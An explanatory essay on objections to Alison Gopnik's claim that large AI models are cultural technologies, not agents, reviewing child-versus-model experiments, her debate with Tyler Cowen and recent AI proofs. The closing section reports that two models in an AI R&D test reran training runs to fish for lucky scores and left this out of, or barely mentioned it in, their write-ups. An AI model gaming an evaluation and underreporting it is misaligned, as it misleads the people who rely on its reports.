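# Criticisms of Alison Gopnik's views on AI and Gopnik's replies

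## What Gopnik claims about large AI models

Alison Gopnik is a psychologist and philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how young children work out cause and effect from very little data. She argues that children learn like scientists, by acting on the world, watching what happens and revising their beliefs.

Gopnik's work on children led her to a view of large AI models that many people in the field reject. These models, which companies train on vast amounts of text and images, are the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Gopnik denies that they are intelligent agents, meaning systems that pursue their own goals and learn by acting on the world. She calls them cultural technologies because, like writing, print and libraries, they change how people pass on what they know. Critics object that newer models reason and discover things, that companies now run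 models as agents that do things no library does, and that it is too early to dismiss the danger of AI systems taking control from people. How much these objections weaken her view depends on which part of it they address.

### The cultural technology view

Gopnik's argument starts from the idea that people learn much of what they know from others. She told the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025), in *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, that technologies such as writing and print strengthened this capacity. Language let people learn from their own grandmothers, and writing extended this to grandmothers in distant places and times. Around the year 2000 nearly all text, pictures and film went digital, so people could copy them without limit and send them anywhere instantly. Gopnik considers this a bigger change than the arrival of large models. She thinks that once so much human work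 was digital, somebody was bound to find a new way to search and summarise it.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Science*, describes how large models are trained. Developers take an enormous body of human text, break it into words and have the model estimate how probable long sequences of those words are. The model can then generate text by predicting which words come next. Tens of thousands of paid workers rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust it, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Users also learn to word their requests to get useful answers. On this description, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants.

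Gopnik's favourite comparison for a large AI model is her university's library. She told Eagleman that the library holds far more knowledge than she could, but that it isn't the sort of thing that can know anything, whereas she can, partly by consulting it. In her view, treating a large model as an intelligent agent is therefore a category mistake, meaning that it applies to one kind of thing a description that belongs to another. She had made the same point two years earlier in the abstract of a talk at Bristol, *Imitation and Innovation in AI*: "Intelligence and agency are the wrong categories" (Gopnik, 2023).

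Gopnik does not mean these claims to belittle the models. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she told the economist Tyler Cowen, who disputed her account of the newest models, that a kitten is a genuinely intelligent agent but probably won't change the world much. Print changed the world without being an intelligent agent.

### Transmission and truth, imitation and innovation

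The library comparison has an obvious weakness, which is that a large model can produce sentences nobody has written before, while a library only contains what people wrote. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) addresses this with two contrasts from the study of human learning.

Yiu and colleagues use "transmission" to mean faithfully passing on what another person thinks or does, whether or not it is true. Children do this a great deal, even copying steps of a complicated action that contribute nothing to the result, a habit psychologists call overimitation. Truth-seeking is a different process. It reconstructs an unknown world from the data that world produces, and new evidence can overturn the answer. The brain does this when it infers objects from the light that reaches the eye, and scientists do it when they infer causes from measurements.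 Yiu and colleagues describe both as solving an inverse problem.

Yiu and colleagues argue that large models serve transmission. Predicting text does not require a model to check a sentence against the world, so they object to "hallucination", the usual word for the false statements that models produce. They deny that large language models distinguish true from false at all, whereas the word suggests a system that normally does and has made a mistake.

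Gopnik extends this point to skills and ideas by contrasting imitation with innovation. Imitation reproduces what others already know, though it can produce some novelty. For example, the many editors of a Wikipedia entry produce a text that none of them could have written alone, and a person who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Yiu and colleagues call this interpolation, or generalising within what people already know. Innovation means discovering something new about the world, either through a causal idea unlike any before it or through exploration that yields new evidence.

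They concede that it is often hard to tell which process produced a performance, since a correct exam answer can come from memory or understanding. So they turned to experiments, in which young children did better than the large models of 2023 at finding new uses for familiar objects and figuring out how an unfamiliar machine works.

Yiu and colleagues also wanted the experiments to show which abilities a system can acquire from human text and images alone, a purpose often missing from the public argument. If a model trained only on language shows some ability, they take this as a sign that imitation is enough to acquire it. This is a reasonable research programme, but any ability a model shows can then be reclassified from innovation to imitation, so that no performance would ever count against the larger claim. The claim stays testable only if someone decides beforehand what would qualify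 as innovation.

Yiu and colleagues also did not rule out innovation by AI altogether. Their paper's title ends with "(Yet)", and they allow that some other AI systems come closer to truth-seeking, especially those that act on a world and learn from the results, though they found these systems still very limited. Gopnik works on such systems herself. In an Oxford lecture in June, Gopnik (2025) contrasted large language models with reinforcement learning systems rewarded for gaining "empowerment", roughly their power to make things happen. She argued that these systems can help capture how children and scientists explore and form theories.

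### Markets and bureaucracies

The *Science* article widened the comparison. Gopnik wrote it with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, and she marks all four as first authors in *Theoretical and Review Papers*, a list on her website. The two halves of its title have different origins. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*, credits Gopnik with the idea of cultural technology, and Gopnik, talking to Eagleman, credited Farrell and Evans with the point about markets.

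A social technology, in this sense, is a system that reorganises information and relations among many people. The market is the clearest case. Without prices, someone with two turnips who wants beads must bargain separately with each owner of beads. A price removes the need to haggle by condensing the wants and costs of millions of strangers into one number, and buyers need not understand how the goods were made. Bureaucracies do something similar when they sort a population into categories. Farrell and colleagues call all such summaries "lossy" because they leave out detail and nobody can reconstruct the original from them. In their view, a large model is a lossy summary of the text and images that went into it.

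Summaries of this kind can do harm by leaving things out. For example, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability that led to the 2008 financial crisis was building.

The comparison with markets strengthens the view where the comparison with libraries was weakest, in explaining how a large model could produce something new. A market price is information that no trader had before the market produced it. If a large model resembles a market as well as a library, it may well produce things that no individual ever wrote, and Farrell and colleagues expect models to reveal patterns across human knowledge that no single person could see. But the more novelty a cultural or social technology can produce, the less anyone can infer from a novel result about whether a large model is such a technology.

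The *Science* article makes a firmer claim about the future than the 2023 paper. Yiu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their research was not meant to decide whether language models are intelligent agents, though they thought it wrong to frame the debate that way. Farrell and colleagues state that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and scaling will not change this", where scaling means building the same designs with more data and computing power. They grant that artificial agents are possible in principle, since human brains produce intelligent agency, but they held in 2025 that all such artificial systems, in robotics for example, were still far from human capacities.

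### The golem and stone soup

For general audiences, Gopnik contrasts the folk tales of the golem and stone soup. She titled an invited talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, *The Golem vs. Stone Soup* (2024).

Gopnik thinks that people who expect a superintelligent machine to seize power are retelling an old story. She told Eagleman that stories about made beings that come alive are much older than computers and never end well. In the legend of the golem, for example, a rabbi in Prague brings a clay figure to life to defend his community, but it goes mad and causes chaos.

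In the other tale, visitors arrive at a village where nobody will give them food. They put stones in a pot of water and announce that they are making stone soup, which would be even better with an onion and a carrot. A villager fetches some, others add barley, buttermilk and a chicken, and the villagers marvel that such good soup came from stones alone. In Gopnik's version, the visitors are technology companies and the stones are a few algorithms. Computer users supply the writing, pictures and carefully worded questions, and poorly paid workers in Kenya supply the ratings. Everyone then admires the resulting intelligence, believing that the companies made it from algorithms alone.

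Gopnik calls this both a debunking story and a positive one, because the soup is richer than anything one villager could have cooked.

### Four separate claims

Gopnik's view of large AI models contains four claims, which critics often treat as one. The first, about *origins*, is that the models' abilities come from what people wrote, drew, rated and asked. The second, about *limits*, is that the models cannot go out and find something new about the world. The third, about *kind*, is that they are cultural technologies, not agents. The fourth, about *risk*, is that problems such as misinformation and concentrated power deserve more attention than a machine takeover.

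In Gopnik's reasoning, these claims support one another. She bases her view of what kind of thing large AI models are mainly on their limits, and that view is her main reason for setting aside the comparison to a golem. But any one of the claims could be wrong even if the others are right.

If a model proves a theorem nobody had proved before, that counts against Gopnik's claim about limits, at least in the broad form she gave Eagleman, that language models can only extrapolate from what people have already done. Her claim about origins may still hold, because the model may have learned its methods of proof from human mathematicians. Her claim about kind may also hold, since markets produce new information too and are not agents.

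If developers improve a model by rewarding correct results, some of its skill comes from practice, and the stone soup story doesn't fully explain it. That would not make the model an agent in Gopnik's sense. She told Eagleman that programs that learned chess and Go by reinforcement were only optimizing for a higher score, whereas children want to find out how the world works.

Even if the claim about origins is true, it also doesn't establish the claim about kind. A university student owes most of what she knows to teachers and books, but she is still an agent. The stone soup story illustrates where a model's abilities come from, but showing that the model can't act for itself takes a further argument. According to a John Templeton Foundation report on a talk she gave in Los Angeles, Gopnik said that changing her mind would take a system that explored the external world autonomously and changed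 what it thought as a result. A system built around a large model could in principle meet that test even if every word it used came from human text.

Gopnik's claim about risk is the least closely connected to her other claims. Something can be an agent and harmless, like her kitten, or dangerous without being an agent, like the markets that failed in 2008, so we can't tell how much harm a large model could do from what kind of thing it is. Farrell and colleagues go further and argue that talk of superintelligent agents ["actively distracts from the real problems"](#).

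Farrell and colleagues count among those problems whether large models will make culture more uniform and who will gain or lose money and power. Gopnik made much the same point to the Templeton Foundation's reporter and called for regulation through legislation, remarking that even a hot-dog stand has to comply with all sorts of rules. Several people at the talk worried that she was underestimating the danger of AI systems that influence life-and-death decisions. That worry is compatible with everything she says about libraries and soup. The history of print can't show whether fear of a takeover draws attention away from other harms, because that is a question about public debate.

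Gopnik has kept to this view in 2026. *human minds are not machines*, the HowTheLightGetsIn festival's announcement of a talk by her, again presents large models as a cultural technology that summarises information from people, and children as explorers who learn by experimenting and playing. Her latest known statement is a July 2026 essay, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, in The Humanist Review, a magazine on a Microsoft AI website. According to the magazine's summary, she now tells three stories to explain what AI still can't do, adding a "digital child" to the golem and the stone soup. The title and summary both emphasise her claim about AI's limits, which is the one experiments can test most directly.

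## Experiments that compare children with AI models

Gopnik was comparing children with language models before ChatGPT existed. In a column for psychologists, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence* (2022), she described a four-year-old who worked out why the clock on Berkeley's clock tower was so high. He decided that people must have put it there so that children couldn't reach it and break it. GPT-3's answer to the same puzzle was that the clock was there to tell the time. The story proves little, since nobody knows what the boy had already heard about clocks. A year later, Gopnik and two Berkeley colleagues, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, published controlled tests of the difference between children and language models.

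### Drawing a circle with a teapot

In one item from the first test, which was about tools, someone has to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. Tracing around the teapot's base makes a circle, even though a teapot looks nothing like a compass. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler doesn't help in drawing a circle. The stove is an irrelevant option. Yiu and colleagues counted the teapot as the innovative choice because choosing it requires some understanding of why tracing a round object leaves a circle. In a separate question, meant to measure imitation, they asked which object goes best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

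The participants were 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. The children watched animations of each problem, while the five models received the problems as text. Because the order of the options affected the models' answers, the researchers ran every problem six times, once for each possible order.

| | Imitation: which object goes with the usual tool | Innovation: which object solves the problem |
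|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random choice among three objects would score about 33%. The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored far below that on innovation, so it favoured the wrong objects rather than guessing.

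GPT-4's results complicate Gopnik's argument. The model scored nine points below the children on innovation, but the published standard errors (3.2 points for the children, 4.3 for GPT-4) are large enough that chance could plausibly explain the gap. Only the adults were clearly ahead of it, and Yiu and colleagues accordingly wrote that GPT-4 was still not as innovative as human adults. Their May 2023 preprint, *Imitation versus Innovation*, had no results for GPT-4 and called the models "much less capable than both adults and children" at finding new tools. The published version, which added GPT-4, called them "less capable than humans".

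### The machine that lights up

The second test used the "blicket detector", which Gopnik and the psychologist David Sobel introduced in 2000. This machine lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. It can follow an "any" rule, where a single blicket turns it on, or an "all" rule, where it needs a combination of blickets. The made-up word and unfamiliar machine are meant to stop anyone from relying on what other people have told them.

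Yiu and colleagues report that even four-year-olds could play freely with a virtual version of the machine, work out which blocks were blickets, and use them to start it. The researchers then described the children's trials to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models failed to infer the general rule from this evidence.

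The 2023 paper gives no model scores for this task, but *Comparing Machines and Children* (Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues, 2023) gives some for LaMDA. The model scored between 0.44 and 1.12 on four versions of the any-or-all problem and, on the same scale, 3.42 on an easy puzzle about one gear pushing another.

The comparison with children was also somewhat indirect. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that children exploring the machine made about 12 moves on average under either rule. They didn't ask the children which rule the machine followed, because young children rarely give a meaningful answer to that kind of question. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) did ask language models such a question, which was whether a new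 machine behaved like one they had already seen or like another. The evidence that preschoolers can infer the "all" rule comes mostly from earlier experiments without any AI.

### What was wrong with the 2023 evidence

The most obvious objection is that the models tested are out of date. Companies have since replaced every model in the 2023 study, and the large gap between text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 already suggested that the results wouldn't hold for later models. Yiu and colleagues allowed for this by putting "(Yet)" in their title and concluding that machines "may need more than large-scale language and images" to match a child. That conclusion is a conjecture about training, so a better score from a later model would not refute it if that model had learned in some other way.

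Another objection is that the children saw animations while the models only read text. Yiu and colleagues reply that in their ongoing work children also solved the tool problems from a text description alone. This helps answer the objection for the teapot problem but not for the machine task, where the children chose their own experiments and the models could only read about them.

The models may also have read about the tests during training. Yiu and colleagues found that some models cited the group's articles on blicket detectors as the source of their answers. Having read about a test would normally raise a model's score, so it can't easily explain why the models of 2023 failed, but it makes later successes harder to interpret. The problem has probably grown, because AI researchers now use the blicket task widely. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), for example, turns it into 45 alternating turns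 of guessing and testing to measure confirmation bias in language models.

### Tests with pictures

Gopnik's group then tested models that accept images. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of visual analogies simple enough for a three-year-old. A participant sees an object change in colour, size, number or orientation, says what changed and how, and then picks the picture in which a new object has changed in the same way. Forty-two children aged three to five each did ten of these problems, and 250 adults covered the whole set.

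A March 2025 revision of the paper includes o1, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Of the four models, o1 performed best. It did well on colour and size but worse than the children on number and mirror reflection. The models were generally better at naming a change than at applying it to a new object. Even when the researchers gave them the correct rule for a change in number or orientation, the models often picked the wrong picture.

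These results are better evidence for Gopnik than the GPT-4 tool scores, because the children outperformed a much stronger model and the models received the pictures. But the tests measure seeing and spatial reasoning, and a system could be poor at mirror images and still be good at finding causes.

### Models that choose their own experiments

Gopnik's claim about AI's limits is largely about exploration, so the most relevant tests are those where a model decides what to try next. Pan, Xie and Wilson used the game Little Alchemy 2 in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025). Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to discover the rest of the game's 720. Only 3,452 of about 260,000 possible combinations produce anything.

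In 500 turns, human players found 42 elements on average. GPT-4o found 35 and two versions of Meta's Llama found 25 and 9, but o1 found 177. According to Pan and colleagues, most of the models tended to try elements they had used little so far. Human players also favoured elements likely to open up many further combinations, such as "human", which leads to 83 new elements, over ones like "alien", which leads to one. Of the models, only o1 did this, and it did so more strongly than people.

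That result is striking, but knowing what words mean helps in Little Alchemy. A player who knows that fire turns water to steam has an advantage, and large models have been trained on a great deal of text about fire and water. Because the game is popular, lists of winning combinations are also likely to be online. The blicket task is harder to solve from general knowledge, so it better tests whether a model can work out something unfamiliar.

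In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the blicket task into a text game in which a model had up to 32 steps to put objects on the machine, take them off and see what happened. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and others with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. All the models did worse with more objects, and worse under the "all" rule than under the "any" rule. A simple program that always picked the most informative test solved every case, so the models could have obtained the information they needed.

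The models chose poor tests, and most of them also drew wrong conclusions when GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the results of ideal tests. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got nearly everything right with those results.

GX-Chen and colleagues then gave models the tasks from earlier experiments with people and found that most models resembled adults more than children. Given evidence that a machine needed a combination, four-year-olds inferred the "all" rule, while adults and most models leaned towards "any". The researchers suggest that the models picked up this bias from text that adults wrote. If so, the result supports Gopnik's claim about where the models' abilities come from. But models don't copy every human bias. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on judgments about an effect with two possible causes, and most models followed the rules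 of probability more closely than people did.

The bias towards "any" was also fairly easy to reduce. GX-Chen and colleagues had a model list many possible explanations, treated them all as equally likely, and told the model to choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough explanations on the list, the model did as well under the "all" rule as under the "any" rule. They did this without retraining the model, so its original failure can't have come from a fixed limit on its abilities.

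### A 2026 result from Gopnik's own group

Yiu and Gopnik co-wrote the newest of these studies, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026). It renamed the blickets "nexioms" and let adults and six models run their own tests on four objects. Four objects and two possible rules give 32 possible explanations. The researchers measured each test by the share of the remaining explanations it ruled out. A test that leaves *N*′ of *N* explanations gains log₂(*N*/*N*′) bits, so one that rules out half of them gains one bit.

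Identifying nexioms takes more work under the "all" rule. Under the "any" rule, an object that turns the machine on by itself is certainly a nexiom. Under the "all" rule, no object works alone, and a group that turns the machine on may include objects that contribute nothing. To succeed, a participant had to name both the right objects and the right rule.

| | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
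| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. When it solved the harder rule, it needed about 10 tests, compared with 11 for the adults who solved it. Samiei and colleagues describe its accuracy more cautiously as close to that of adults. They also emphasise that even strong models generally stayed below the "top" human participants, but they defined that group as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten it on accuracy. The evidence for GPT-5's lead is also limited, because its 24 trials per rule were only six different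 puzzles, each run four times.

The experiment also casts doubt on the 2023 comparison. Samiei and colleagues had some adults watch another person's tests without running any themselves. Under the "all" rule, 45% of these observers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who had run the tests. Like the observers, the language models in the 2023 study ran no tests themselves. They read about experiments that children had chosen, so some of their disadvantage may have come from the set-up.

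The 2026 experiment included no children, so it can't show whether GPT-5 would beat a four-year-old. GPT-5 is also the newest model with a known result on any of these tasks, so there are none for the leading models of late 2026.

### Children and control

Gopnik's group has not published a direct reply to the objection that its 2023 evidence is out of date. Its recent work has turned to what makes children explore. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) defines empowerment, the idea from Gopnik's Oxford lecture, more exactly as the mutual information between actions and outcomes, or how well someone's actions predict what happens next. Empowerment is high only if the outcomes vary and the person controls them. A dimmer dial gives more empowerment than a light switch, but a dial that sets the brightness at random gives less than either.

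Researchers showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that made stars. One always made the same size, one made random sizes, and one made a size that depended on which slot the participant used. When the researchers added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the right slot on the right machine. About half the children wanted to keep the third machine, which let them control the size, for making new things. When choosing a machine for play, the children split about evenly among the three.

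Yiu and colleagues think that a reward for empowerment might also help machines learn about causes. They didn't test any AI models, but they repeat the claim that language models have "very limited causal inference and learning capacities", citing work from 2021 to 2024. GPT-5's scores on at least one causal task don't fit that description. A paper by Samiei and colleagues, which shares two authors with the earlier one, appeared about six months later and acknowledges that GPT-5 came close to adults. This is the closest Gopnik's group has come to revising the claim.

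### Puzzles with known answers

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the answer in advance, which made scoring possible but meant that participants' discoveries were new only to them. In the nexiom task, participants didn't have to think of the two possible rules, because the researchers described both before asking which one applied. A scientist facing an unexplained disease isn't given a list of possible causes. A good score therefore shows that a system can choose useful tests and draw the right conclusion from them, which is part of innovation, but it doesn't show that the system can come up with an idea nobody has given it. AI proofs of open problems are better evidence on that point, although mathematics involves no experiments on the physical world.

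A model's success has also become harder to interpret. Yiu and colleagues could credit success to imitation only if the model had learned from human text alone, and in 2023 they already worried that human feedback complicated this inference for GPT-4. Companies now also train reasoning models by rewarding correct results, so we can't tell from GPT-5's score whether it learned to experiment from people's writing or from practice.

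Accuracy scores also don't measure motivation, which is very important to Gopnik. Toddlers don't need to be told to find out what a new toy does. GX-Chen and colleagues began their instructions to the models with "You are an intelligent, curious agent" and told them to identify the blickets. A fairer test of Gopnik's claim would be to give a model an unfamiliar machine and no goal, and see whether it tried anything.

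## Reasoning models and new discoveries

In a podcast conversation recorded on 30 October 2025, Gopnik described generative AI as a way of getting information from other people, and Cowen told her that this seemed wrong to him. He said the *Science* article ignored reasoning models, which could now prove some theorems. He also said that almost every day AI systems made some discovery, often minor, that had not been on the internet before.

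Cowen was nearly right about the article. Farrell and colleagues mention such models only once, to point out that even the newest "regularly begin from dialogue with their human users". This shows that users regularly start the work, but it doesn't settle whether they or the models then do it.

### The exchange with Cowen

Gopnik replied that reasoning models work the same way as all the others. People have written down the steps they took to solve mathematical problems, she said, and a model can find a statistical pattern in those steps and reproduce it on another problem. Cowen answered that the models do much more than that. He said that even the people who build them can't fully explain how they work, but that from o1 to o3 to GPT-5 the models had become better at reasoning that wasn't simply copied from a human.

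Gopnik granted that the models are mysteriously good at picking up patterns, but denied that people, or even animals, think this way. She said models would impress her if they designed experiments revealing something about the world that nobody around them already knew.

Cowen said the models already did this in biology. He gave no example, and Gopnik didn't respond to the point. She compared them to a child in a multiplication class who has learned a formula, and said the models were often bad at basic arithmetic. She thought they still hallucinated because their training rewards them for producing what people like, whereas even a baby is trying to find out what is true.

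Cowen replied that hallucination rates were falling fast and that GPT-5 would beat him in an economics test. He also thought GPT-5 Pro would outperform a very good lawyer on a typical query. Gopnik asked whether he or the Berkeley library knew more. She added that nobody thinks a legal code is a lawyer, even though it contains more law than any lawyer can remember and having it written down makes legal work easier.

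The comparison suits an exam that mostly tests knowledge, but not Cowen's next example, an economics problem that he had made up and nobody had seen before, on which he said the model beat most human economists. A legal code can't solve a new problem by itself, because lawyers have to work out how its rules apply to cases that its drafters never imagined.

Gopnik then asked whether the model would have a novel insight about economics or only use the apparatus economists already have. Cowen conceded that the demand curve would still slope downwards, but he thought it mattered that the model found the answer when the humans perhaps didn't. Most economists also spend their careers applying existing apparatus, so Gopnik's standard would exclude a lot of work that people ordinarily call intelligent.

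Gopnik also said that nobody knew yet how this would turn out. Her main reason for scepticism was robotics, which lags far behind language models. Two-year-olds experiment on the real world, and she said large models are really not good at that. But her test doesn't require a body. The head of a laboratory can design experiments for years without touching a pipette, and a model could likewise send instructions to technicians.

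### What reward adds to reading

Gopnik's account of reasoning models leaves out the part of their training in which developers reward them for correct answers, whether or not anyone likes those answers.

Gopnik's coauthor James Evans, who also works at Google, helped produce a clear demonstration. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Correct answers earned 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%. Over 250 training steps, the model's accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%.

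The model's written reasoning also began to include passages that questioned or contradicted earlier ones, although the researchers didn't reward this, and by step 120 it was written as "we". Kim and colleagues call this a "society of thought", meaning text that reads like an exchange between several points of view. They found the same patterns in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, across 8,262 problems. Comparable models without this training showed them much less, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning.

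To find out whether the habit improves the answers, the researchers identified a feature in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that becomes active on words such as "Oh!" in conversation. When they strengthened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

This is weaker evidence for an inner society than it sounds. The feature marks surprise, and strengthening it also made the model check its work far more often, which could help even without a second voice. Strengthening a random conversational feature produced a gain only about four percentage points larger than strengthening a random non-conversational one.

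Still, the training experiment counts against Gopnik's statement that reasoning models work the same way as other models. Practice gave this model a skill that training on text alone hadn't. She could reply that the text models learn from is full of people arguing with one another, so the reward may have strengthened a pattern that was already there. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a model's reasoning is a simulated human group or a single computational mind simulating one.

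### Evans's change of position

Evans soon went further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, written with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026). They keep the *Science* article's account of where the models' abilities come from, citing the article for it, and describe every parameter of a language model as "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". They also reject the idea of a single machine that makes itself superintelligent. But they write about AI systems as minds, predict that most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion will be non-biological, and say that in a very real sense this explosion is "already here".

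Evans and his 2025 coauthors warned that it is easy to treat markets and states as if they were agents. In the 2026 essay, he and his new coauthors write that a corporation or state acts with "collective agency", and that a Sumerian system of grain accounts was functionally more intelligent than the scribe who ran it.

This view of what a large model is differs from the *Science* article's, though Evans and colleagues don't present it as a change of mind. Signs of it were already in the 2025 *Science* article, which proposed "society-like" groups of large models that would debate one another. The article depended on a contrast between social technology and intelligence, which the later essay removes. If a system of accounts can be intelligent, calling a large model a social technology doesn't show that it lacks intelligence.

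The other two coauthors, Farrell and Shalizi, have not followed Evans. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they still say it is a category mistake to expect large models to turn into agents with motives of their own.

### Could recombination explain any success?

Gopnik's answers to Cowen rely on the idea that models recombine what people have already worked out. Farrell set out a generous version of this idea in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, an August 2025 post in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He argues that people solve many problems with stock formulas and conventions, so a machine that combines these in new ways could be very useful. But he sees the formulas as what remains of people's past experiments with the world, not a means of running new ones.

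People can dismiss any discovery as "recombination" if they use the word loosely. Every mathematical proof, including those written by humans, combines accepted axioms and rules of inference. If that is enough to make a model's proof a recombination, then the word doesn't distinguish models' proofs from mathematicians' proofs.

A narrower meaning, applying a known method to a new problem, does let a model disprove the claim. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a likely example. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, asked ChatGPT about a conjecture that world-class mathematicians had failed to prove. ChatGPT proved it by a method that no human had thought of, and experts believe the method may have further uses. A defender of Gopnik could say that the method was built from familiar ideas, but so are most methods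 that people invent.

Her test of designing experiments is more useful, because she said in advance what would count. That answers the worry that she could reclassify any success as imitation, at least for this type of success. To pass, a model would have to choose the experiment itself, not just analyse data from one that people had planned. Specialists would also have to learn something new about the world from the result.

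### Is a proof a discovery?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof's 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several checking programs. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

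This proof doesn't meet Gopnik's test if the test is read literally. It involved no experiment, and although nobody had proved the hypothesis before, mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true. It also isn't clear that prime numbers belong to "the world" as she uses the phrase, because she was contrasting text with the external reality that a toddler explores by hand.

The Navier-Stokes problem comes closer to that reality because it concerns the equations for how fluids move. AI solved it in September 2026, and Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* describes the result as proof that these equations are fundamentally flawed. Even so, the discovery is about the equations, and making it required no measurements of real fluids.

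The proofs weaken Gopnik's other claims to Cowen more. A system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis is not much like a child who has learned the formula for multiplication, because there was no formula to learn. Gopnik had also asked whether a model could offer a novel insight or would only use existing apparatus. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March 2026 that people prize problems like this one partly because they are "pretty sure" that a solution needs new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If Tao is right, the proof contains the kind of insight Gopnik asked about. Mathematicians can't confirm this yet because, as Williams explains, the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

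Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier result that bears on exploration. An employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in trying it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), thought this showed that AI could do interesting research and not just solve the specific problems people give it.

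To illustrate what she means by exploration, Gopnik told Cowen about giving her two-year-old son a whole avocado and a spoon. He banged the avocado, turned it over and tried everything except getting it into his mouth. Claude's detour was much less free, because Claude stayed close to the problem it had been given, but it did produce something nobody had asked for.

Gopnik's latest known statement about AI, her July 2026 essay, came out before all of these results except possibly Price's.

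### Experiments with noisy results

A mathematician or a model can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct. Experiments rarely give such clear answers, so success in mathematics may not predict success in the laboratory well. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. Neither is answering Gopnik, but the outcome of her test depends on which of them is right.

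Research on AI itself is a useful intermediate case, because a model can run the experiments without help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

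Neither model came close to matching the published method. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of its gain, but Sol's technique made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seemed to have copied earlier methods to get even that. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models also repeated training runs with almost no changes, so that one would eventually score better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

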